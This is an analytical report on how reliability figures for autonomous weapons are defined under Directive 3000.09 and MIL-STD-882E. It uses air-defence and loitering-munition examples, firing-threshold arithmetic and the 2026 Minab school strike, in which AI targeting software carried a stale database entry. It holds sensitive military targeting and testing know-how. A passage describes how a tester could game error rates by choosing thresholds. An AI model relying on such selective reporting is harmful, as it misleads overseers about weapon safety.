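# Failure events and exposure units in reliability claims for autonomous weapons

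## What an engagement is and what a reliability figure says

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets on its own after someone has activated it. Engaging a target means using force against it. A weapon that selects its own targets can use force against the wrong object, such as an airliner or a tank on its own side, which is why people argue about how reliable these weapons are.

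A reliability figure is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities for failure, and people must decide what to count as each. Suppose a weapon is on guard continuously for a year, fires on twelve occasions and on one of them hits a friendly aircraft. It would be correct to report either one failure in 8,760 hours or one failure in twelve engagements. Both figures also depend on counting the hit on the friendly aircraft as a failure but not, for example, an enemy missile that the weapon failed to stop.

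### The steps of an engagement

Two weapons serve as examples throughout. An air-defence battery is a ground unit with a radar, a control station and launchers for interceptor missiles. In this example, it defends an air base. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead. It flies to an area, circles while its sensors search the ground, then dives at a target and destroys itself in the explosion.

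The battery and the munition both begin by detecting objects. The battery's radar sends out pulses and registers the echoes, while software on the munition marks patches in the camera image that might be vehicles. Each object that the sensors register and pass on for classification counts as one detection. Most detections lead to nothing, because most of what flies or drives past is not a target. Tracking software then joins successive detections of the same object into a path with a speed and a heading. Classification then determines what the object is. The battery sorts objects into missiles, aircraft and drones by their speed, their height and the shape of the radar return. The munition's software compares the image with patterns it has learned from pictures of tanks and trucks.

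Knowing what type of object has been detected does not establish which side it belongs to. For aircraft, the battery can send a coded radio query, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft answers with the right code. A missing reply is weak evidence that the aircraft is hostile, because the transponder may have failed, the codes may be out of date, or the aircraft may be a civilian one that never had the military code. Identification is usually harder for the munition, because ground vehicles seldom carry a transponder it could query. It has to rely on the vehicle's appearance and location, and two armies may use the same model of tank.

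Then a person or the software decides whether to attack by checking the object against the mission's rules on target type, area and time. If the object qualifies, the battery launches or the munition dives. The last step is assessment. The battery's radar shows whether the target is still flying, and the crew or the software can fire again if it is. The munition is destroyed in its attack, so people may never learn what it hit unless another sensor covers the spot.

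From here on, an engagement means one decision to use force against one object or group, together with the shots that carry it out. Firing two interceptors at one incoming missile counts as one engagement.

A weapon can perform nearly all of these steps by itself and still not be autonomous. According to the Department of Defense, a *semi-autonomous* weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, prioritize them, time the shot and home in at the end, provided an operator decides which targets to engage. With the battery in manual mode, a crew member approves each engagement. In automatic mode, the software carries out the steps from detection to launch and the crew can only step in to stop it, which makes the battery an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon.

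The same munition can be semi-autonomous or not, depending on how specific the operator's order is. An operator who sends it against one particular formation of tanks has selected the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. Sending it to find any tank of a certain model does not count as selecting the target, because under the directive a type of target is not a specific target group.

How much of this exists in the field is less clear than the marketing suggests. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone still takes three to six people, and nobody has fielded a drone that does the whole job unaided, although Russia's V2U comes closest. A few pages later, the same analysis describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", so even specialists are inconsistent about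 what counts as autonomous. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors updating the definitions over rewriting them, but it also starts from the lack of an agreed meaning. CSIS adds that the choice of target is moving from the munition to software that commands many munitions at once, and proposes counting that software as a weapon too. If software at headquarters picks the target and the drone only flies there, the drone's failure rate leaves out the step most likely to cause an attack on the wrong object.

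### The four parts of a reliability figure

A hypothetical reliability claim for the battery is "fewer than one erroneous engagement per 1,000 engagements, with civilian air traffic nearby and no jamming, at 95% confidence." An erroneous engagement is an engagement of a non-target, meaning any person or object that the commander did not intend to attack, whether friendly, civilian or neutral.

The claim has four parts. The *failure event* is what is counted, here an erroneous engagement. Counting only friendly aircraft destroyed would improve the figure without any change to the battery. The *exposure unit* is what the count is divided by, here an engagement, though it could also be an hour of operation or a detection. The *conditions* are the circumstances in which the figure holds, including the traffic, jamming, weather, mode of operation and enemy behaviour. The *confidence* is how far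 the data support the figure.

Three erroneous engagements in 1,500 give an error rate of 1 in 500, or 0.2%. A rate measured in a test is an estimate of the weapon's true rate, which is the rate testers would find if they could keep testing forever under the same conditions. In a short test, an unreliable weapon may make few errors by chance.

If the battery completes 100 test engagements without an error, its observed error rate is zero, but that should not be taken as the true rate. A weapon that errs once in 100 engagements on average would produce the same record more than a third of the time, and one that errs three times in 100 would do so about one time in twenty. Testers who work at 95% confidence rule out any true rate that would produce so good a result less than one time in twenty. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the 95% upper bound, which is about 3% for 100 engagements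 without an error. The same method works when errors occur. Two errors in 1,000 engagements give an observed rate of 0.2% and an upper bound of roughly 0.6%.

The 95% is how often the procedure would produce a correct bound if the whole set of tests were repeated many times. It does not mean that the weapon works 95% of the time, or that 95% of its engagements are correct. It also accounts only for chance variation in the test results. If every test took place in clear weather against drones that flew straight, the bound applies only to those conditions, however many tests there were.

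### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 directive replaced a 2012 directive of the same title. Its guidelines aim to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", roughly the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Three passages directly concern reliability.

The first concerns testing. Hardware and software must go through verification and realistic trials. These must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon functions as anticipated against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, that it completes engagements within the time and area its commander intended (or else breaks off or gets further operator input), and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small.

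The glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The Department of Defense adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The caveat is sensible because a battery that never fires would avoid all erroneous engagements but fail to stop any missiles.

The third passage gives an official the job of turning such words into numbers. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" that a weapon's autonomous functions must meet, as well as standards and metrics for assessing reliability. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all non-AI elements of these weapons. For AI, the official works with the department's chief AI officer to develop testable requirements for implementing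 the department's ethical principles and responsible-AI strategy. One of those principles, "Reliable", calls for testing within well-defined uses but doesn't set a level to reach.

In addition to testing, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Before development, they check that plans exist to establish reliability "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", so a weapon that could do more harm needs stronger evidence. Before fielding, they check that testing has assessed reliability under realistic conditions and that somebody will monitor the weapon for changes in environment, data or use that could cause failures. An approved weapon may need another review if its algorithms, targets or intended environment change substantially. The Deputy Secretary of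 Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The battery is exempt from the senior review if operators supervise it and it targets only objects, such as missiles and drones, while defending a manned installation against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in large numbers. The munition that searches for any tank of a given model is not exempt, but the testing rules apply to both weapons.

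The directive addresses the four parts unevenly. It defines failures and unintended engagements, which can be counted, and describes the conditions in general terms, as realistic ones with an active enemy. For confidence, it gives the word "sufficient" but no percentage. It gives no exposure unit. Because it does not specify whether "acceptable levels" are per engagement, per hour or per deployment, even someone who had a number could not fill it in. The directive covers everything from guided munitions to networked air defence, and a single figure for all of them would make no sense, so it is reasonable to leave thresholds to an official who can set them weapon by weapon. But the directive does not require that official to publish them, so an outsider cannot tell from it what the Pentagon would accept.

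### Where the policy stood in late 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), of 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. News coverage up to 2 December 2026 reports no reissued directive, and therefore no new metric. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon does not always announce such updates. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a memo of 30 November that sets target dates for a new four-star headquarters for drones and other unmanned weapons. The dates she reports do not include one for updating the directive.

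The memorandum defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". This covers two of the four parts, the failure and the conditions, but omits the exposure unit and the confidence. The White House also ordered standardized methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, by 3 October. These methods might supply the missing parts, but the order provides for classified versions and for publication only "where appropriate".

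Other Pentagon papers from the autumn have the same gap, at least as the press reports them. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarizes a 28 September memo on counter-drone weapons, which are similar to our battery, as directing officials to grant interim approvals when testing points to "low or manageable risk". MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a 19 October letter in which the leaders of the new command's founding project promise that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the military buys in quantity. Such evidence can be good, but using it still requires a rule for what to count, and in combat it is easier to tell that a weapon hit something than to tell whether it hit the right target.

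Counting also requires someone to monitor the weapon after it is fielded. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten include surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage, so the survey is little evidence about any particular weapon. A Senate panel has approved rules that would require autonomous weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes. If the rules become law, these records would provide at least some basis for counting.

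*ШІ отримує більше свободи*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Главком, relays a Washington Post report that the American and Russian delegations to international talks in Geneva removed from a draft text, in September, the requirement that AI systems in weapons act "predictably" and "reliably". The Post's report relies on three unnamed sources.

The change that most directly affects reliability figures may be in doctrine. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure US forces use to decide what to fire at. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, and NDTV carried the report. A new chapter states that humans currently initiate actions, but predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The document also warns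 against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible for what happens in their area.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". A statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes further and attributes to Directive 3000.09 the position that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's standard is instead "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it includes an approval procedure for weapons that select and engage targets with no further operator input.

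What a failure rate measures depends on who initiates the engagement. When a crew member must approve every engagement, they reject some of the software's mistakes before these become engagements, so the rate measures the combined performance of person and machine. A crew that only monitors has to notice a mistake and stop it before impact, and a battery under missile attack may leave them only seconds to do so. Test results from the battery's manual mode are therefore poor evidence about its automatic mode, even though both modes use the same radar, software and missiles.

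## Wrong decision or harmful outcome: two ways to define a failure

An air-defence crew can count its battery's failures as wrong decisions, meaning the times it fired at a non-target, or as harmful outcomes, meaning unintended deaths, injuries and damage. The two counts can differ because the battery may fire at the wrong aircraft and miss, or hit the right target and also kill people nearby.

The table has an invented example of each combination. "Harm" covers only people and things the commander did not intend to attack, so the loss of an enemy tank does not count.

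| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Error: the weapon engages a non-target** | The battery takes a friendly jet for a missile and shoots it down. | The battery fires at the friendly jet, but the interceptor misses. |
| **No error: the weapon engages its intended target** | The munition destroys an enemy tank, and fragments kill a civilian in a nearby house. The law of war permits the attack. | The battery destroys an enemy drone over empty ground. |

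An error that causes no harm is a near miss. If an air-defense battery misidentifies a jet and fires on it, the jet's escape is not evidence that the battery identifies aircraft well. The pilot may have turned sharply or the interceptor's fuse may have failed, and the same mistake could kill a pilot next time.

Leaving out near misses can also make less accurate interceptors look safer. Suppose the battery fires at friendly aircraft ten times. It destroys eight of them if its interceptors hit 80% of the time, but only four if they hit 40% of the time. If only destroyed aircraft count as failures, the battery with the worse interceptors has half the failure rate, although it identifies aircraft just as badly and stops fewer real attackers.

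Safety features that act after launch similarly reduce the harm count but not the error count, though for better reasons. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, quotes a Pentagon plan under which safety reviews of future weapons would consider features such as a pre-planned abort after launch. If a munition dives at a civilian truck and then aborts, the driver is saved, but the munition has still selected the wrong target.

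### What the official definitions cover

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines "failure" and "unintended engagement" separately. It defines a failure as a real or perceived loss of function, or the "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The directive lists possible causes, including human error, coding errors, jamming and decoys. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the list repeats one from the 2012 directive.

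This definition is very broad. A munition that fails to explode and a jammed radar both count as failures, even if no non-target is ever in danger. Because of the word "perceived", a working radar also counts if its crew believe it is faulty. A failure figure based on this definition would mostly describe breakdowns and give little information about attacks on the wrong target.

The 2023 directive defines an unintended engagement more narrowly, as the use of force "against" people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The Department of Defense's earlier *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) referred to force "resulting in damage to" such people or objects, in a definition quoted in full by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group. A 2017 amendment only updated titles and references, so the earlier wording appears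 to have stood until 2023.

The new wording shifts the definition from outcomes towards decisions. Firing an interceptor at a friendly jet and missing was not an unintended engagement under the 2012 text, because it damaged nothing, but it is one now. If a battery fires at ten friendly aircraft and hits four, the count is four under the old wording and ten under the new. Anyone comparing figures from before and after 2023 would have to check which wording the testers used.

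The directive also requires designers to follow Military Standard 882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which applies to military equipment in general. Its central event is the "mishap", an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, loss of or damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. This definition does not refer to targets or decisions, so it covers a mechanic losing a hand in a launcher as well as the harm to the pilot of the friendly jet.

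The standard sorts possible mishaps into four classes by severity. A mishap is *catastrophic* if it could result in death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. *Critical* covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, and losses from $1 million up to $10 million. *Marginal* starts at one lost working day or a loss of $100,000, and anything less severe is *negligible*.

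Under these classes, the same wrong decision can be rated differently depending on the loss it causes. If the battery shoots down a friendly drone, the result is negligible if the drone is worth $50,000, critical if it is worth $2 million and catastrophic if it is worth $15 million. The top class is not subdivided, so it includes both the death of one pilot and the loss of an airliner with 200 people aboard. Accident reports use a different scale. According to the U.S. Air Force, the top class on that scale, Class A, starts at $2.5 million, so a $3 million loss would be in the top class there but only critical under 882E.

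Engineers then combine the severity class with a probability level. A catastrophic mishap still rates as a medium risk at the "improbable" level, which generally means less than one in a million. Training and warnings cannot move a hazard into the "eliminated" level. A well-trained crew may make our battery less likely to shoot down a friendly jet, but the engineers must keep that hazard on their list.

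Near misses can reveal hazards, although they are not mishaps. The standard defines a *hazard* as a condition that could lead to a mishap, and engineers rate its severity by the harm it could cause. If the battery fires at a piloted jet and misses, the shot has revealed a catastrophic hazard.

The text of 882E changed slightly in September 2023. A commercial catalogue lists that edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as current, and a safety supplement from May 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still cites 882E. Hales lists no changes to the definition of a mishap or to the severity classes, but does list a new definition of "civilian harm". It covers civilian deaths and injuries and damage to civilian objects from military operations during hostilities, whether or not anyone made a mistake. Further changes are possible, because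 slides from the National Defense Industrial Association describe a working group that will recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace parts of it.

The three definitions give different answers in some fairly ordinary cases.

| Case | Failure (directive) | Unintended engagement (directive, 2023) | Mishap (882E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery mistakes a friendly jet for a missile and destroys it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
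| The battery fires at the jet and misses | Yes | Yes | No, but it reveals a hazard |
| The munition hits the right tank and lawfully kills a civilian nearby | No | Depends on the commander's orders | Unclear |
| The munition works as designed on wrong target data and kills a driver | Depends what the "system" includes | Depends what the commander "intended" | Yes |
| The battery lets a missile through, and it kills people on the base | Yes | No | Unclear |

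The word "unintentional" makes it hard to say whether the death in the lawful attack was a "mishap". The commander did not aim at the civilian but may have expected the death and attacked anyway. The foreword to 882E speaks of "accidental death", and it seems odd to call this death an accident. But the commander did not want the civilian to die, so "unintentional" isn't clearly wrong. The new definition of civilian harm avoids the problem by leaving intention out.

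### A weapon that works as designed on bad data

Suppose an intelligence officer gives the loitering munition pictures of a type of truck that he believes carries rockets, but that a relief agency actually uses to carry food. The munition's sensors and software work correctly, and it searches its area, finds a truck that matches the pictures and destroys it.

Whether this is a failure under the directive depends on what the "system" includes. If it includes the officer and his pictures, the system did not perform as intended, and the department lists human error as a cause of failure. There was no failure if the system is only the munition. A manufacturer has an obvious reason to prefer this narrower definition.

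"Unintended engagement" is similarly ambiguous. The commander intended this attack if his target is described as "trucks that match the pictures", but not if it is described as "rocket launchers", because this truck was not one. A reliability claim should use the description that made the object worth attacking, here "rocket launcher". Otherwise the count would omit every failure caused by wrong target data, which can kill as many people as a faulty classifier.

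The standard's definition handles this case better. The driver died and nobody intended to kill a relief worker, so it was a mishap, regardless of how well the munition worked. Counting outcomes has the advantage that people do not first have to agree on which part of the system went wrong.

The disadvantage of defining a failure by its outcome is that an outcome reveals little about its cause. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Whatever weapon was involved, it may have missed the base, or somebody may have listed the school as a military building. Either error would have caused the same deaths, but a better guidance system would have prevented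 only the first.

### Why no test range can reproduce "unacceptable"

The 2023 definition of an unintended engagement mostly concerns decisions, but one clause also covers outcomes. Collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians or their property, counts when it reaches unacceptable levels "beyond those consistent with the law of war, ROE, and commander's intent". ROE stands for rules of engagement, the orders on when and how troops may use force. A munition that hits the right tank can therefore still produce an unintended engagement if it causes too much collateral damage.

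The law of war permits some incidental harm to civilians, as long as the harm an attacker expects is not excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Suppose the munition destroys a tank and kills three people in the house next to it. A military lawyer might accept those deaths if the tank was about to fire on a column of troops, but not if its crew had abandoned it a week earlier. Only the strike on the abandoned tank would count as an unintended engagement, even though the munition's sensors, software, dive and explosion could be identical in both cases.

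The law is only one of the limits on an attack. Rules of engagement are often stricter, and the commander's orders can be stricter still. If the commander has forbidden attacks near occupied houses, even deaths that the law would permit are inconsistent with the commander's intent and should count as failures. Relaxing that order would lower the weapon's failure rate even if the weapon behaved the same way.

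Testers on a range can measure how far a munition lands from its aim point and how far its fragments fly, and they can put dummies in a house and count how many are hit. They cannot reproduce what a tank was worth to a commander on a particular day, or what the commander knew about the people in a house. They could ask lawyers to judge written scenarios, but the results would depend on the lawyers as much as on the munition, and competent lawyers might disagree about the difficult scenarios.

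The practical solution is to decide what counts as a failure before the test. Officials could decide, for instance, that any attack within 100 metres of an occupied building is a failure, and testers could then count failures by measuring distances. The result would show how often the munition's attacks break that rule, but not how often they cause unacceptable collateral damage, because some attacks at 90 metres would be justified and some at 110 metres would not.

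Outsiders have little chance of learning how officials decide in practice what counts as a failure. DefenseScoop (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive and about specific weapons in the review process. Without published cases, outsiders cannot tell whether two reviewers would count the same strike the same way.

### Failing to engage a real attacker

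The battery can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a cruise missile approaches along a route that friendly aircraft use, and the software classifies it as a friendly aircraft. The battery holds its fire and the missile kills several people on the base. The battery's count of erroneous engagements is still zero, because it has not attacked a non-target.

Under the directive, this is a failure because the battery did not perform as intended, but it is not an unintended engagement. Whether it is a mishap is debatable. The battery's crew did not intend the deaths, but the enemy did, and a safety standard's definition of a mishap was probably written with accidents in mind.

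The battery's firing threshold links the two kinds of error. Suppose the software gives each object a probability *p* of being an attacker. Let *E* be the loss from an erroneous engagement and *M* the loss from letting an attacker through. For simplicity, assume that interceptors always hit and cost nothing.

If the battery fires, the expected cost is the chance that the object is a non-target times the cost of hitting it, or (1 − *p*) × *E*. If it holds fire, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Firing is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *E*, which is the same as

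*p* > *E* / (*E* + *M*).

If both errors are equally bad, the battery should fire whenever *p* is above 0.5. If an erroneous engagement is nine times as bad as a missed attacker, it should fire only when *p* is above 0.9. A claim that counts only erroneous engagements gives no weight to missed attackers, which sets *M* to zero and raises the threshold to 1. Since *p* can never be greater than 1, the best battery by that standard never fires.

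The following invented results are for 1,000 objects, of which 100 are attackers and 900 are non-targets.

| Battery fires when *p* is above | Attackers engaged | Attackers missed | Erroneous engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 85 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 (never fires) | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The radar and the software are the same in every row. Someone could improve the figure for erroneous engagements by raising the threshold, but this would put the people on the base at greater risk. The battery that never fires has a perfect record per hour of operation, but its error rate per engagement is undefined because it has no engagements. The battery set at 0.99 gets its clean record per engagement by firing only in the easiest cases. With no errors in only 60 engagements, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is still about 5%.

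The directive rules out a battery that never fires, because the weapon must also meet its mission objectives, so *M* in the formula must be greater than zero. But the department does not set a value for *M*, and it defines reducing failures only as reducing unintended engagements. Missed attackers count only to the extent that they affect the mission objectives, which someone else has to specify.

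A claim about erroneous engagements must therefore include the share of real attackers that the battery fails to engage, measured at the same threshold. Otherwise, a careless or dishonest tester could measure erroneous engagements at a threshold of 0.99 and missed attackers at 0.5, then report no erroneous engagements and only three missed attackers, a combination that no single threshold in the table achieves.

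### Whether to count decisions or outcomes

The best argument for counting decisions is that testers can observe them often and safely, whereas they cannot run a trial that lets the battery kill a pilot. To observe a decision, they can fly a friendly jet past the battery with the launchers disconnected and record whether the software issues a launch command.

A trial that counted deaths, even if it were possible, would take much longer than one that counted errors. Suppose one erroneous engagement in five kills somebody, and testers want to show at 95% confidence that fewer than one engagement in 500 causes a death in this way. If they count deaths, they need about 1,500 engagements without one. If they count errors, they need to show that fewer than one engagement in 100 is erroneous, which takes about 300 engagements without an error. The shorter test is valid only if the one-in-five figure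 is right. That figure would change with the size of the warhead and the number of people nearby, and testers cannot measure it using unmanned targets.

The argument for defining failures by outcome is that errors matter because of the harm they cause. A simple count of erroneous engagements gives a mistaken attack on a drone the same weight as one on a full airliner. It also leaves out civilians killed in attacks on the right target, and in a crowded city they may outnumber the victims of mistaken identity. A government could therefore truthfully report very few erroneous engagements while its weapons killed many civilians.

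For test results, it seems better to count wrong decisions and record separately how serious each error could have been. The severity classes in 882E suit this because they already depend on what could happen. A *catastrophic engagement error* would be an erroneous engagement that could have killed someone, whether or not it did, so an interceptor fired in error that narrowly misses a piloted jet would count as one. This count would not measure civilian harm from correct engagements, which needs a separate count from actual operations.

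The weak point of this definition is the word "could". A live warhead could kill somebody almost anywhere, since an unseen person may always be behind a wall. If the definition is read loosely, nearly every error by the munition would be catastrophic, and the class would no longer separate an attack on an empty truck from an attack on a bus. Testers would have to decide beforehand how likely a death must be for an error to count as catastrophic, for example one chance in ten given what was around the target, and publish that threshold with the result.

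## Friendly forces, civilians, neutrals and escalation: four failure events

An erroneous engagement can kill a friendly pilot, a family in a car or the passengers on a neutral country's airliner. A single error rate combines these cases. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires reviewers to check before development that a weapon's design "accounts for risks to non-targets", but it has no separate categories for friendly forces, civilians and neutrals, and it does not contain the word "escalation".

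One reason to count these events separately is that some are more likely to be discovered than others. An army nearly always notices the loss of one of its own jets, but it may never learn that a loitering munition killed a civilian driver on an empty road. Suppose a type of munition hits 20 friendly and 20 civilian vehicles, and the army learns of 19 of the friendly hits and 5 of the civilian ones. Its records would make the weapon look almost four times as dangerous to its own side as to civilians.

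### Fratricide

Fratricide is an engagement of one's own or allied forces. When the victim is an aircraft, the evidence is about as good as any available in war. Planners know which jets took off and when each should return, and an air-defence battery's computer can log every launch. If a jet disappears near the battery within seconds of a launch, investigators will suspect fratricide. US Patriot batteries shot down British and American jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and nobody could have overlooked those losses.

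On the ground, an army soon knows that it has lost a tank but may not know who destroyed it. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found traces of depleted uranium on some American vehicles and concluded that American tanks had hit them, because Iraqi shells did not contain it. A munition that strikes a friendly truck near the front at night could also be mistaken for enemy fire until someone examines the fragments.

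Near misses are easier to overlook. The battery's crew may believe they fired at an enemy missile that got away, while the pilot may believe an enemy fired at him. Somebody has to compare the battery's log with the jet's flight path to find the error.

The people at risk are the friendly crews within the weapon's reach, and their own side can usually count them. An air force knows from its flight records how many of its aircraft passed the battery in a month. An army has less exact knowledge of its own trucks, but it still knows far more about them than about civilian cars on the same roads.

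Without firing anything, testers can also examine the main safeguard against shooting down friendly aircraft. They fly friendly aircraft past the battery with the transponders working, switched off or set to old codes. They record how often the battery gets a valid reply, and whether the software would fire when it gets none. Suppose 2% of friendly aircraft fail to give a valid reply, and the software would fire at 2% of those. The battery would then fire at one in 2,500 of the friendly aircraft that pass it (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004).

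Repeating the query will probably work if interference blocked the first reply, but a crew that has set the wrong code will give the wrong answer every time. A wrong code contributed to one of the worst American friendly-fire cases. On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots had queried the helicopters electronically, but the helicopter crews were using a code meant for flights outside the zone. The pilots then flew past to look and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones.

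The Pentagon knew the same day whom its pilots had killed but took months to work out why. Testing the transponders alone would have revealed no fault, because they sent the codes the crews had selected. A useful test of identification therefore has to include how units distribute codes and the mistakes crews make with them.

### Civilian harm

Civilian harm can come from a mistaken attack on civilians or from an attack on the right target near them. Only the mistaken attack is an erroneous engagement, so the two need separate counts.

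The attacker often cannot see either kind of event. The munition's camera stops at impact, and a collapsed building hides the people inside it. The witnesses, hospitals and morgues are usually on the enemy's side of the front, where the attacker's investigators cannot go. The enemy government can go there, but it may exaggerate the losses or conceal that soldiers were among the dead. Investigators must rely on satellite images, videos, missile fragments and lists of names, which is why civilian counts are often disputed.

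The number of people at risk is also hard to establish, and it can change by the hour. The school in Minab, Iran, took in 403 children every morning, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). At midnight it would have been nearly empty, and the same mistake about the building would have killed few people or none.

### What investigators have found out about Minab

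On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. ABC Color lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Other counts are as high as 175 or more.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the cause, based on interviews with unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. According to these officials, the missiles hit the school because people had put it on the target list, not because they missed the naval base next door. The officials said the school was listed because a military database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

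The classification had once been correct. The school grounds belonged to the base until 2015, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026). Satellite images show walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base by 2017, and brightly painted walls beside a soccer pitch by 2018. At least one US analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, so the people choosing targets in 2026 did not see the remark there.

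The officials also described a rush, as the administration wanted an overwhelming first blow. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had recently cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and the team at Central Command, which carried out the attack, had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, a step that was routine but not mandatory. The Los Angeles Times leaves open whether a review would have caught the error.

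AI was involved through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan and coordinate operations. The old classification was entered into Maven with the other potential targets, and Maven's output included the site among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but much of that work took several minutes with Maven.

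The officials said some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir denies that it is responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and says there is no evidence that its software caused the strike. A person familiar with the matter said that after the strike the company added a function that re-checks the intelligence behind a target. The addition doesn't show that the earlier version malfunctioned, since software can work as specified and still lack a check that its users assume it has.

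Targeting experts cited by NDTV suggest automatically comparing proposed targets with public sites such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. This fairly simple check might have helped in Minab, where the school had a website and online maps labelled it as a school.

None of these accounts describes an autonomous weapon. People approved the target and ordered the launch, and the missiles flew to their assigned location. Minab therefore does not count as a failure of any autonomous weapon. It is relevant because a munition that selected buildings from the same database would have used the same wrong entry, and fewer people would have been able to notice the error.

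A UN fact-finding mission gave a somewhat different explanation in September. It concluded that US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found the attackers reckless and considered the strike a war crime. An old database entry and a false report about a commander could both have contributed, but they call for different remedies, because an up-to-date map would correct the entry without showing whether a commander was in the building.

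The recklessness finding also makes the strike hard to classify. An attacker who fires despite knowing of a substantial risk that a building is civilian has chosen to take that risk, as well as making an identification error. The strike would still count as an erroneous engagement if the commander meant to hit a military site. But using the resulting rate to measure how well the sensors or databases work would treat the attacker's choice as a sensor or database failure.

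Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible for the strike, according to the Los Angeles Times. President Trump first blamed Iran, but within two weeks news organizations reported that a preliminary inquiry had found otherwise. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, linked the impact to a US attack in testimony to the House of Representatives. In late November, nine months after the strike, ABC Color reported that the US government had still not acknowledged responsibility and that the Pentagon had not released its findings.

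The report had been nearly complete for months by then, according to officials cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was ongoing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline by not declaring the report complete.

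The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces also hit a sports centre in the city of Lamerd on the same day, killing or injuring 22 civilians, but Central Command had said in March that it launched no strikes into Lamerd that day. An American count based on Central Command's statement would enter zero for Lamerd, whatever definition it used.

### Engagement of a neutral

In law, a neutral state is one that takes no part in an armed conflict between other states. The warring sides may not attack its territory. Its merchant ships and airliners are generally protected too, but they can lose that protection, for example if a ship carries weapons to the enemy and refuses to stop after a warning. A ship can therefore become a lawful target while its hull, flag and radar return stay the same. No sensor measures neutrality directly, so the weapon or its crew must infer it from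 identity, route and behaviour.

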